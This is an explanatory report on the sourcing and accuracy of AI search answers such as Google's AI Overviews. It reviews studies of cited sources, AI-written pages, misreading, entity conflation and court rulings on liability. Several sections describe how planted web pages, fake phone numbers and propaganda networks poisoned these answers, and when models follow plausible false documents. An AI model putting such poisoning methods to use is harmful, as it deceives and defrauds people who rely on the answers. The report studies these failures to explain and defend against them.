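A shift between publishers may explain part of this. The Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the top results but 4.7% of the overviews' citations, and Britain's National Health Service supplied 3.1% of the top results but 1.5% of the citations. The commercial sites WebMD and Healthline each had a slightly larger share of the citations than of the top results. The sites of the US National Institutes of Health were the largest source in both groups, with about 12% of each.

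These criteria measure how openly a page presents its authors and evidence, not whether it is right. Agnoli and colleagues compared the page scores with physicians' standards for a good answer and found correlations of −0.05 for one checklist and 0.10 for the other, so page scores had almost no relationship to answer quality. Leaving out video also removed a major source. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) reports that YouTube was the most cited domain in Google's health overviews in the United States. Hospitals and amateurs both publish there, so any single credibility score for YouTube is nearly meaningless.

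The difference between the findings of Aral's team and Xu's is harder to explain. Xu and colleagues suggest that the broad categories used by Aral's team hide differences between sites. This can only partly explain it, because they repeated their test with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual reporting and the overviews' sources still scored higher. Aral and colleagues used that website's credibility tiers instead, and merged "medium" with "low". Grossman and colleagues kept the tiers separate for searches about US politicians. They found that 11.4% of the overviews' rated sources were medium or low, compared with 10.6% for ordinary results, but only 0.5% and 0.2% were low. If the same holds for the larger study by Aral's team, most of its "low credibility" sources were medium-rated outlets, not conspiracy sites.

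Aral's team took its questions from fixed research collections and finished in November 2025, while Xu's used trending US searches from the following spring, after Google had upgraded the model behind its overviews. Both studies are also weakened by missing ratings. Only about a fifth of the websites in the first study had one, and in the second the scale covered 60.4% of the overviews' citations and 48.6% of first-page links. The second study's result also depended heavily on which sites were included. When Xu and colleagues kept only sites that also appeared in a second set of news ratings, the overviews' lead on their main scale shrank to 0.008. A further measure, which estimates reliability from the links between news sites, showed no significant difference. The overviews' large lead over the full first page therefore seems to come mostly from citing fewer social platforms, and there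 is little sign that they pick better publications.

### How far the sources overlap

Google said in 2024 that overviews show only information "backed up by top web results", but Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in an overview appeared nowhere on the first page of results for the same search, and only 31.5% were among the top five results. The missing sites scored slightly higher for credibility than the cited sites that did appear (0.757 against 0.724), and far fewer of them were social or video platforms. A source's absence from the first page is therefore a poor reason to distrust it, although it means that a reader cannot check an overview just by scrolling down.

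The overlap looks even smaller when researchers match exact pages. Grossman and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of pages that appear on both lists by the number of distinct pages across the two. Two nine-page lists that share three pages contain 15 distinct pages, so their similarity is 3/15 = 0.2. The average similarity between Overviews and ordinary results was 0.18, with 0.08 for shopping keywords and 0.24 for debate questions. The similarity between Overviews and Gemini's answers was lower than the average, at 0.11, although Google makes both.

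Random variation explains little of this, since overviews from two runs of the same search had a similarity of 0.66. A low overlap also doesn't prove that either list is bad. On the measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, Google's ordinary results were less similar to Bing's (0.14) than to the overviews' sources (0.23), yet few people would conclude that Google or Bing must be unreliable.

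Other measures of overlap give higher figures. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews cited 44.4% of the top five health results. Huang and colleagues compared the 100 domains each system used most across all their questions, and found that overviews and Google's ordinary results had 68 in common. Google's two systems therefore rely on many of the same large websites, but often pick different pages for a given question. Query fan-out is a likely reason, because a page can rank highly in one of the model's extra searches without ranking highly for the words the user typed. The extra pages may also come from further down Google's list. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that Gemini's overlap with Google's top 100 links was more than 75% on one collection of questions.

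Products from other companies differ more from Google's results. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compares the domains in Google's top ten results with those that several models cited for 1,000 requests such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones". The median overlap was 14.3% for Perplexity's model, 8.7% for Claude, 8.5% for Gemini and zero for GPT-4o. Someone who asks a second assistant about a phone may well get an answer based on different evidence, which is useful if both sets of pages are reliable.

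### Pages written by AI

Some of the pages that answer features cite were written by language models. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four products 712 questions about politics, health and the environment and collected 26,266 different sources. They could extract text from 19,154 of these. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged about 16% of those.

| Product | Share of cited sources flagged as AI-written |
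|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The flagged pages were spread thinly over many websites. More than a quarter of the domains with readable pages had at least one flagged page, and two-thirds of those domains had exactly one. Flagged pages appeared on government and news sites as well as obscure ones. One of the larger contributors was factually.co, which has the warning "Accuracy is hard" on its homepage and describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool."

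The true share could be higher. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked the detector on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material, and it missed 31.4% of them. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be around 23%. False alarms are probably a smaller problem, as the detector flagged none of 200 human-written texts. But those texts all dated from before 2022, and many people now have a model polish pages they wrote themselves, which makes the boundary between human and AI writing less clear.

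A page written by AI can still be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the flagged pages were. The particular danger is that someone publishes a model's mistake, and an answer feature then retrieves the page and repeats the mistake with a citation.

The audit covered the Gemini assistant but not AI Overviews. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of Overviews by Kakimov and colleagues, who examined searches on "your money or your life" topics, Google's term for subjects such as health and finance where bad information can do serious harm. Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers accounted for each document's search rank. This suggests that the preference arises partly when the system chooses among the pages it has found, and not only because AI-written pages rank well.

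## Sources planted to deceive the system

Some people try to fool search engines because appearing in a widely read answer can bring money or political influence. The humorist who wrote about eating rocks was probably not trying to do this.

Spammers have long targeted search engines, but a list of links shows who published each result, so a reader can discount a company's praise of its own product and look at the next result. An answer feature combines material from different publishers in a single style, so a sentence from a stranger's blog reads just like one from a hospital's website. People who trust the search engine may then trust the stranger too. The links beside the text help only the readers who open them.

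A planted page can affect an answer only if the search retrieves it and the model uses it, as Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*. Both are more likely in a data void, where a dishonest page has little competition and the model may see nothing that contradicts it. Competition is only a partial defense. In earlier experiments that Mochizuki and colleagues review, models tended to favor the claim with more documents behind it, but the minority claim could still appear in the answer.

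### An invented hot-dog contest

In 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested how little effort this takes. He described the test in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. On his personal website, which gets little traffic, he published an article ranking the technology journalists who were best at eating hot dogs. It cited a fictional contest in South Dakota and put Germain first, ahead of real colleagues who had agreed to appear and reporters he had made up. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. Their answers were supported but not correct, like the answer that copied the old weedkiller label.

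Germain also invented a group of traffic police famous for hula-hooping. Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for them while interviewing him and got an AI Overview that praised a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who does not exist.

Another reporter's attempt failed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article naming herself the winner of a later contest, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects that more pages mentioned his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated it to explain that it was false. If he is right, a correction can strengthen the falsehood it corrects, at least when the system counts mentions of a claim whether or not they support it. One failure is weak evidence for that, but it suggests that a single planted page works best when no other page covers its subject.

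Germain also found companies using this trick to influence answers about health and personal finance, including reviews of a medical product that drew on a fake study. He mentioned research in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, roughly 44% of the time cited a ranking in which a company had put itself first. Such a ranking may be sincere, and even accurate, but a reader of the summary may not learn that the company ranked itself.

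### A false football player and false phone numbers

In August 2026, federal prosecutors in Oregon charged Daejon Love, 35, and an alleged accomplice with wire fraud and conspiracy. They allege that Love posed as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, a National Football League (NFL) team, met women through dating apps and persuaded them to put money into fake investments. Investigators identified 26 victims and losses of about $1.3 million, according to *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (Hong, 2026). The 49ers and the NFL told investigators that they had never employed Love.

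Some of the women became suspicious and looked Love up online. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a court document in which investigators state that search engines and AI "occasionally" identified him as a genuine 49ers player because of his false social media posts. The entertainment site Revolt reports that the *Los Angeles Times* reviewed an Instagram story in which Love showed an AI Overview calling him a 49ers receiver and commented, "That's not me, that's Google." The overview had apparently only repeated his own claims, but he could present it as independent confirmation.

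The screenshot would be weak evidence by itself because it comes from a man accused of faking his bank balances, but the investigators' statement supports it. Collier (2026) adds in *The Romance Scam That Fooled Google and AI* that their own searches for Love's name in January sometimes gave the false result.

The alleged scheme began in February 2022, more than two years before AI Overviews reached the general public in the United States, and it also relied on romance, video calls and fake account balances, so Google's false answers can explain only part of it. It is unclear from "occasionally" how many women a false answer convinced. It is also unclear whether Love set out to mislead Google, since he could have written the same posts to impress people. But the false answers appeared when women were trying to check his story, when a correct answer would have helped most.

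NFL rosters were better evidence, and Defector's *Daejon Love Will Go Down As A Scammer For The Ages* (2026) points out that they are public. According to TMZ's *Woman Says Fake 49ers Player Daejon Love's Story Fell Apart Fast* (2026), one woman found out he was lying by checking a roster. But a roster lists only the people who do play, so a system has to look for Love's name and treat its absence as evidence, while his own posts state the false claim outright. This is another example of the problem that few web pages explicitly say something is false.

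False customer-service numbers deceive people who have less reason to be suspicious. A traveler with a canceled flight wants to talk to the airline quickly and may give card details to whoever answers. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reported in September that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI were directing people to fake call centers for airlines, travel platforms and banks. A month later, *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) reported that travelers were losing thousands of dollars to fake numbers that Google displayed. Cases like these come to light because someone lost money or spotted the fraud, so they cannot show how often an answer feature gives a false number.

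Some wrong phone numbers may not come from fraudsters. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* describes how people searching for the nonemergency police line in Salem, Oregon, got the phone number of the husband of Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher. He started receiving voicemails about erratic drivers. His number appeared nowhere else on the internet, so Mitchell concluded that Google's AI had made it up. A spam filter would not have prevented this mistake, because there was no bad page to remove. Checking the number against the police department's website could have caught it, and would also catch a planted number.

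Shoppers face a similar risk. *ChatGPT empoisonné* (Baba Aissa, 2026) summarizes a *Guardian* investigation into scammers who got clones of a well-known brand's online shop into ChatGPT's answers after the brand's own website disappeared, which left the clones with less competition.

### Propaganda for chatbots

The best-known political case is a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that it has about 150 sites, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites mostly copy material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government officials. Few people seem to read them. The technology news site The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots,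 study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network appeared to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, and called the practice "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

The main evidence that planting sources works comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and published the results in March 2025. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that the chatbots repeated the false story 33.55% of the time, gave no real response 18.22% of the time and debunked it the remaining 48%.

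A failure rate of one in three is bad, but it applies only to questions about those 15 stories, not to all chatbot answers about Russia or Ukraine. NewsGuard withheld the results for individual chatbots, so a few poor performers could account for many of the failures.

It is harder still to show that the Pravda network caused the errors. Its sites copy from others, so a chatbot could have picked up the same story from Russian state media or a social media post. Some of the questions may also have been data voids, in which case more good reporting might help as much as better filtering. Even where the network was responsible, the model could have learned the story in training or found it in a search, and dropping a page from a search index is much easier than removing a claim from a trained model. A stronger test would compare the network's stories with equally obscure falsehoods that it had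 not spread. The NewsGuard test is good evidence that chatbots repeated Russian falsehoods in early 2025, but weak evidence that they did so because the network flooded the web with copies.

### How easily outsiders can publish on the cited sites

Mochizuki and colleagues measured the opportunity for such attacks without carrying one out. They grouped the sources that AI systems cited according to how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there. Low-barrier sources are personal blogs and platforms such as Reddit and X, where anyone can register and post. News organizations and companies are medium-barrier sources because they usually have some editorial process, and universities and governments are high-barrier sources. The study counted political parties' websites separately.

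The team wrote 20 questions about policy and ideology, such as whether a party currently puts restraining debt ahead of investing for growth. They wrote a version of each question for nine Japanese and five American parties, for a total of 280. In September 2025 they put every version five times to each of three models with web search, collecting 4,200 answers.

| Model | Citations to the party's own site, Japan | Citations to the party's own site, US | Other source type that stood out in US answers |
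|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 63.0% | 43.9% | High barrier, 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.9% | 28.1% | Medium barrier, 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.9% | 27.0% | Low barrier, 30.9% |

Mochizuki and colleagues conclude that answers to American political questions are more exposed to planted material than answers to Japanese ones. The American answers did rely more on outside sources, but many of these were news organizations, universities and government sites, where planting a page is hard. The share of citations that go to low-barrier sources, where planting is easier, is a better guide to the risk, and it depended heavily on the model. The paper's summary puts this share at about 30%, but its detailed results give that figure only for Gemini on American questions. For GPT-5 on the same questions it was at most 7.9%, because other classes of source account for the rest.

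A party's obscurity affected which sources the models cited. For the small Libertarian and Constitution parties in the United States, GPT-5 took more than 90% of its citations from the party's own site, while the other two models took around 40% of theirs from low-barrier sources. A party's own site is hard to infiltrate and the best evidence of its stated position, but it is a poor place to learn about the party's failures.

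The study also compared the wording of the answers with the cited pages. Low-barrier sources made up a larger share of the loose matches than of the close ones, which suggests that they shaped the answers less than their share of citations would indicate. But a planted page may need to contribute only one name or phone number to deceive a user. The team planted no pages, so the results show where an attacker could publish but not whether the attack would succeed. The team also tested the models through developer interfaces, not the consumer products. Three of the four authors work at QueryLift, a Tokyo company.

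### Google's defense and its spam policy

Germain says Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. Google argues that its ranking and spam protections block most such material and that the test searches were unrealistic.

The second point is fair about hot dogs. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's search trend data shows a flat line for the topic. But the fraud cases involve ordinary searches, such as looking up an airline's phone number or checking the name of someone from a dating app. Few people may ever search for any one name, but a fraudster doesn't need many, because he has already met the people who will search for his. A rare search can therefore be both realistic and dangerous, and its answer is easy to corrupt partly because the search is rare.

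The first point is harder to test. AI Overviews work with Google's existing quality and ranking systems, which must remove a great deal of spam before any model processes it. The fraud cases do not contradict the claim that Google blocks most planted material, and the word "occasionally" in the Love case is consistent with it. But "most" is a weak assurance when a single wrong answer can cost someone thousands of dollars. The fake call centers are also harder for Google to explain than the hot dogs. Airlines and banks have official websites, so a lack of genuine pages is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

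In May 2026, Google clarified that its spam rules cover generated answers. Its policy now defines spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers, and sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) points out that the change only confirmed that existing rules apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode.

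Those rules ban hidden text, mass-produced pages with little value and the reuse of expired web addresses to exploit their old reputation, all of which leave traces that software can look for. The rules are less suited to other kinds of deception. Germain's article was a single page with nothing hidden, and it differed from an ordinary blog post only in its intent and its falsehood. Love's claims were on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn, and Google cannot reasonably penalize an entire social network because one member lied about his job. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on the difficulty of enforcing the policy at the source. Spammers may also adapt as the models and filters improve.

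For phone numbers, at least, Google could rely less on detecting planted sources by showing a company's number only when the company's own site confirms it. This would sometimes leave a stranded traveler without a number, but that is a much smaller harm than connecting the traveler to a thief.

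## Writing the answer from the sources

An AI-generated answer can be wrong even when its sources are good. AI tools for legal research search professional collections of cases and statutes, so satire and spam should rarely reach them. In *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025), the best tool tested, Lexis+ AI, still answered only 65% of questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42%. Some of the other answers were refusals or missed the point, while others contained false statements or cited sources that did not support their claims. Retrieval can fail in a legal database too, so not all of these errors come from the writing stage. But a model can also write a wrong answer after retrieving the right page, as Google's AI Overviews have done in several ways.

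### Misread pages

One of the answers Oumi checked for the *New York Times* was about what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. According to The Star, the overview's answer was that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organization's own website, which lists Ma among 165 inductees since 1998.

Denying a fact takes more reading than confirming it. One line of the list is enough to show that Ma is a member, but showing that he isn't takes the whole list. If the system gave the model an extract with 40 of the names, the model could have read it correctly and still missed him. It could also have had the full list and overlooked his entry. Either way, the overview denied his membership because the model hadn't found his name, much as it did with Hulk Hogan's death. It would have been safer to say, "The page I found does not give the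 year."

Another question asked for the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* attributes the mistake to misreading. The Neuse is the larger river and also flows past Goldsboro, so the two names would often appear together in a model's training data. If the model used "river" and "Goldsboro" but ignored "west", it would give this answer. The error is hard to spot because the Neuse is also a river near Goldsboro.

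### Conflicting pages, old figures and lost conditions

The wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum was partly a failure of retrieval, but the overview also gave 1987 without mentioning that its Wikipedia source gave both 1986 and 1987. Marley died in 1981 and the museum opened on the fifth anniversary of his death, so the overview could have worked out that 1986 was correct, or at least reported both years. But a "when" question calls for a single date, and a model trained to give direct answers will tend to supply one.

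Sometimes two figures conflict only because one is older. A news story about a fee increase normally gives last year's amount as well as the new one, so even a current page can lead a model to give an old figure as today's. The model has to match each number to its date, which is harder when the date is in the headline and the extract leaves the headline out.

Dropping a qualification can make an answer false even if the other words stay the same. In 2025, plastic surgeons asked a Frankfurt court to stop an AI Overview about penis enlargement procedures. The court refused because the text was "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*. A shorter overview might have omitted the context that kept the answer from being false, and a reader who stopped after the first sentence might have missed it.

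### Model memory against retrieved text

When a retrieved page contradicts what the model learned in training, the model has to favor one of them. The best-known measurement of which it favors is *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), which tested six models on nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered first from memory and then with a document that contained the answer. The researchers also altered the answer in the document, by amounts ranging from small to absurd, and recorded whether the model gave the altered answer.

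They defined two opposite faults. If *r*(*q*) is the model's answer from memory and *r*(*q* | *c*) is its answer after reading document *c*, then

context bias = P(*r*(*q* | *c*) is wrong, given that *c* is wrong and *r*(*q*) is right)

prior bias = P(*r*(*q* | *c*) is wrong, given that *c* is right and *r*(*q*) is wrong)

A model with high context bias repeats errors from bad pages. Tests should also measure prior bias, the tendency to ignore good pages, because a model that ignored every document would have no context bias. The table shows the results and lists separately the answers that matched neither the model's memory nor the document.

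| Model | Kept its correct memory when the text was wrong | Followed the wrong text | Gave some other answer | Followed the text when the text was right and its memory wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
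| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

When a document contradicted a model's memory, the model usually followed the document. According to the paper's summary, models gave up a correct memory for a false document over 60% of the time, but only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did so that often. Claude Opus did so about half as often and accepted corrections as readily as GPT-4o, so a model can reject more false documents without rejecting more correct ones.

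This skill's usefulness depends on the quality of the search. The paper reports an accuracy of 74.3% for Opus, which is the average of 90.1% when the document is right and 58.5% when it is wrong, so it treats the two cases as equally common. If the document is instead right in a share *s* of the conflicts, Opus answers correctly in 0.901*s* + 0.585(1 − *s*) of them, while a model that simply copies the document is right in *s*. The two are equal when *s* is about 0.86. If the search engine is right more often than that when it disagrees with the model, copying is more accurate than even the most discerning model in the test. A developer with an excellent search engine therefore has some reason to train a model to defer to it, even though the model will then sometimes repeat a joke or a planted page.

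Wu and colleagues found that two things made a model less likely to follow the text, one of which was implausibility. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o gave 20 milligrams from memory. When given a document with the correct figure, it answered 30. When the researchers changed the figure in the document to 45, it answered 45, an error that a patient or nurse could also believe. When they changed it to 3, 12 or 300, the model still answered 20.

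The other was the model's confidence, measured as the probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer from memory. The higher this probability, the less often the model replaced that answer with the one on the page. False pages should therefore have the most influence when the subject is obscure, because the model's memory of it is weak, and when the error is small enough to look plausible. A fake airline phone number meets both conditions, since a model is unlikely to remember the real number and a wrong one looks just as plausible. With a well-known fact, the risk is instead that the model may answer from memory even when a page has newer information.

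Answers that matched neither the model's memory nor the document it was given may be the hardest for a reader to trace. GPT-4o, answering from memory, gave 1975 as the year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee. The correct year was 1976. When given a document altered to say 1987, it answered 1977.

*ClashEval* has weaknesses. GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers from the source pages, and some are wrong. One printed example gives about 49 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 meters of speed skating, which takes the best skaters over 12 minutes. Most of the tests supplied a single document, whereas a search product supplies several. The models tested are long out of date, and their percentages cannot be applied to Gemini 4. But retrieved text still sways newer models, as the 2026 experiment by Xie and colleagues showed for unanswerable questions.

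Wu and colleagues also improved accuracy by using token probabilities to help choose between the model's answers with and without the documents. A search company could do the same with its own model, but it would have to generate an extra answer without the documents, and that answer can be wrong even when the model gives it a high probability.

### Copying and overriding inside the model

Researchers have also looked for this conflict inside the model. Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens, such as a retrieved passage, to the place where the model is writing. Feed-forward networks then add associations learned in training. In the weedkiller example, an attention head might bring "48" forward from the label while a feed-forward network makes "24", which was common in older pages, more likely.

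Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied unsupported statements in small open models of the Llama family. These statements tended to appear when certain feed-forward networks contributed too strongly and the attention heads that normally copy from the retrieved text failed to carry its content through. When the researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward contribution, the models made fewer unsupported statements. This intervention is better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone.

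A search company should not necessarily maximize copying. *ReDeEP* defines hallucination as a departure from the sources, and the same adjustment that makes a model follow the current label would make it follow the old one too. The method helps keep an answer close to its sources but doesn't check whether those sources are reliable.

### Long inputs and persuasive pages

Wu and colleagues tested whether giving a model more pages protects it against a bad one. They added four documents on similar subjects to each question for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. The models followed the false document less often, but the extra documents also diluted correct information. Overall accuracy fell, and more answers matched neither the original document nor the models' memory.

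Long inputs themselves cause some errors. Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, tested 18 models in *Context Rot* (2025) and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. In one test, the models answered questions about past conversations much better when given only the few hundred relevant tokens than when given a full history of more than 100,000 tokens that contained the same information. The models also did worse when the input included passages that resembled the answer but weren't the answer.

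That result is particularly relevant to search, because search engines select pages that resemble the question. The extra pages are usually about similar things, such as other versions of the product, other towns with the same name or last year's rules, and the model has to keep them apart. Query fan-out makes a good page more likely to reach the model, but it also adds more of these similar pages, and with them more chances to pick up the wrong detail. Retrieving widely therefore helps only if the system then selects strictly.

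Models are also poor at judging which of several conflicting pages to believe. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models real web pages that argued for opposite answers to disputed questions. The models relied heavily on how closely a page addressed the question and largely ignored signs of reliability that people use, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

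One plausible reason for this is that training on documents mostly rewards a model for finding the passage that answers the question, and in most exercises the supplied passage is true. A model can judge relevance from the text itself, but reliability often depends on who published the text and how they know, which the extract may not show. Anyone who titles a page with the exact question and answers it in the first line therefore has a good chance of persuading a model, whether they are an honest expert or a company praising its own product.

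### When two people or firms become one

Google's AI Mode attributed another former professor's suspension, criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits to a German doctor, according to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*. The doctor had been a professor and chief physician at a university hospital until the end of June 2026. The false claims appeared in a detailed answer to a search for his name with the word "Freistellung", meaning suspension from duties. A colleague alerted him to the answer on August 28, 2026.

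The doctor wrote to Google the same day and explained the mistake. Google replied that it would take no action, and it kept to this after a formal warning from his lawyer in September. Searches with different wording then produced similar text. The regional court in Aachen eventually issued an interim injunction prohibiting the false answers.

A Munich publishing group had a similar experience in January. When someone typed the name of its online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"). The resulting AI Overview began with "yes", described subscription traps, unexpected invoices and frequent changes of name, and then advised readers how to protect themselves. Its first source was a law firm's warning about another company. According to the court's judgment, LG München I (2026), none of the linked pages connected that company with the publishers. The University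 of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), explains that the other company is suspected of illegal practices, so much of the overview may have been true of that company.

Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this "entity conflation". The error is an unstated assumption that two sources describe the same entity. One page might say that Dr. M was a professor at a university hospital, and another that a former university professor was suspended and convicted. "Dr. M was convicted" follows only if both pages describe the same man, and neither page says so. Selecting extracts makes the mistake easier, because an extract may mention only "the professor" when his name is in the paragraph before it.

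The searches themselves probably contributed. Both combined a name with an accusation, and when no page connects the two, a search engine still returns the nearest matches, some about the named party and some about the accusation. A list of links keeps these separate, each under its own headline, but a model has to write a single answer about the named party and can easily attach the accusation to that party. In Aachen, the doctor's recent departure from his hospital may have made the other man's story seem to fit him.

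Merging different people's identities is an error that is harder to detect than inventing a conviction. A fact-checker who looked up the suspension, the conviction and the lawsuits would find that they all happened. One who read the cited pages could also miss the error by checking only for the events and not for the person they concerned. Strictly, the answer is both incorrect and unsupported, because each claim includes the person it is about.

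A system could reduce the risk by requiring more than a shared name or profession before it combines pages about people or companies. Employers, dates, addresses and company registration numbers would often distinguish them. Where these are missing, the answer could describe the two parties separately or leave out the accusation. Google's system could evidently tell the two apart, because a later overview about the publisher included a warning not to confuse it with the dubious company. But that overview appeared after the publishers had complained, and a search on February 10, eight days after their first complaint, still produced much the same accusations.

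### Whose statement it is

The publishers sued, and on May 28, 2026 the Munich court held Google directly liable for the overviews. German law normally treats a search engine as an indirect contributor to the content of its results. The search engine has to act only when someone notifies it of an obvious violation, because it cannot investigate every page it lists. Google argued that this rule covered AI Overviews, since they automatically display information from other people's websites.

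Google also argued that the complaints had not shown an obvious violation, because it could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other firms. It said that customers had posted genuine criticism of the publishers on review sites and forums, including complaints about undelivered subscriptions and name changes, and that the disputed text no longer appeared. It added that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links.

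The court answered the main argument by examining the overview's text. The overview presented its findings in its own words and order, began by affirming the accusation, and ended with advice. Most importantly, it contained statements that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court attributed these statements to Google because Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms.

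In the court's view, the reasons for protecting search engines didn't apply to overviews either. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had limited search engines' duties in 2018 partly because nobody could use the web sensibly without a search engine. An overview is convenient, but the links below it already make the web usable. Google can also check an overview without contacting any outside publisher, by comparing the text with the pages behind it.

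The court's most persuasive point is that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victim of a false statement that took some effort to disprove might have nobody to hold responsible. Someone defamed by an ordinary web page can take action against its publisher. A false statement created by merging two identities has no such publisher. In this case, the law firm that warned about the other company never mentioned the plaintiffs.

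The judges were not persuaded by the links either. They compared an overview to a newspaper headline that makes sense by itself, for which the newspaper is liable even if the article corrects it. They also observed that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every one. Google repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify" in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

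The court accepted that Google can in principle rely on freedom of expression. It gave this little weight because the opinion at issue came from an algorithm and so expressed nobody's conviction, and because it rested on false facts. Security Management overstates the judgment when it reports that the court found AI statements to have no free speech protection.

The ruling is only an interim injunction. The court treated the alleged connection between the firms as untrue based on a sworn statement that Google had not effectively rebutted, and it prohibited eight of the ten statements the larger publisher had challenged. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) in June that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that it planned to appeal.

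Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court sided with Google in another case about AI Overviews, rejecting a perfume company's application (LG Berlin II, 2026). The company had objected to answers that named its brands and pointed readers to cheaper imitations. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the court reasoned that users see such text as a way of presenting search results, not as Google's own advertising. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* presents the two decisions as contradictory.

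The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Berlin court had to decide whether Google was using a trademark in its own commerce, and the Munich court had to decide whether Google had made a false accusation. The cases also differed in whether the sources supported the answers. The perfume answers in the Berlin case stayed close to the search results and included a link for each statement, while the Munich overview made claims that its sources did not contain.

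Neither decision settles whether Google is liable when an overview faithfully repeats a false accusation from a real page. Under part of the Munich court's reasoning, Google would be liable because the overview would still use its own words and structure. But the court gave most weight to the statements missing from the sources, and the argument that the victim has nobody else to sue would not apply.

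Other German courts have addressed related questions in different ways. The Frankfurt court that ruled against the surgeons accepted that a false overview could break competition law. In September 2025, a Hamburg court prohibited a chatbot's false claim that an association received state funding. In May 2026, the higher regional court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, whose ruling would carry more weight than those of the lower courts. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees these decisions as converging with the one from Munich, but does not discuss the Berlin case.

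American courts start from different rules. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over ChatGPT's false statement to a journalist that a lawsuit accused the host of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. The Munich court took nearly the opposite view of a reader's duty to check. In a case closer to the German ones, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over a false statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. He had sued other solar firms. Google responded publicly that most overviews are accurate and that it had quickly fixed the mistake.

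A company may also try to deny responsibility for what its AI says. After its customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a discount, Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own promises. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) cites the case in arguing that AI Overviews involve editorial discretion, as newspaper articles do, and that liability is an important way to make companies care about accuracy.

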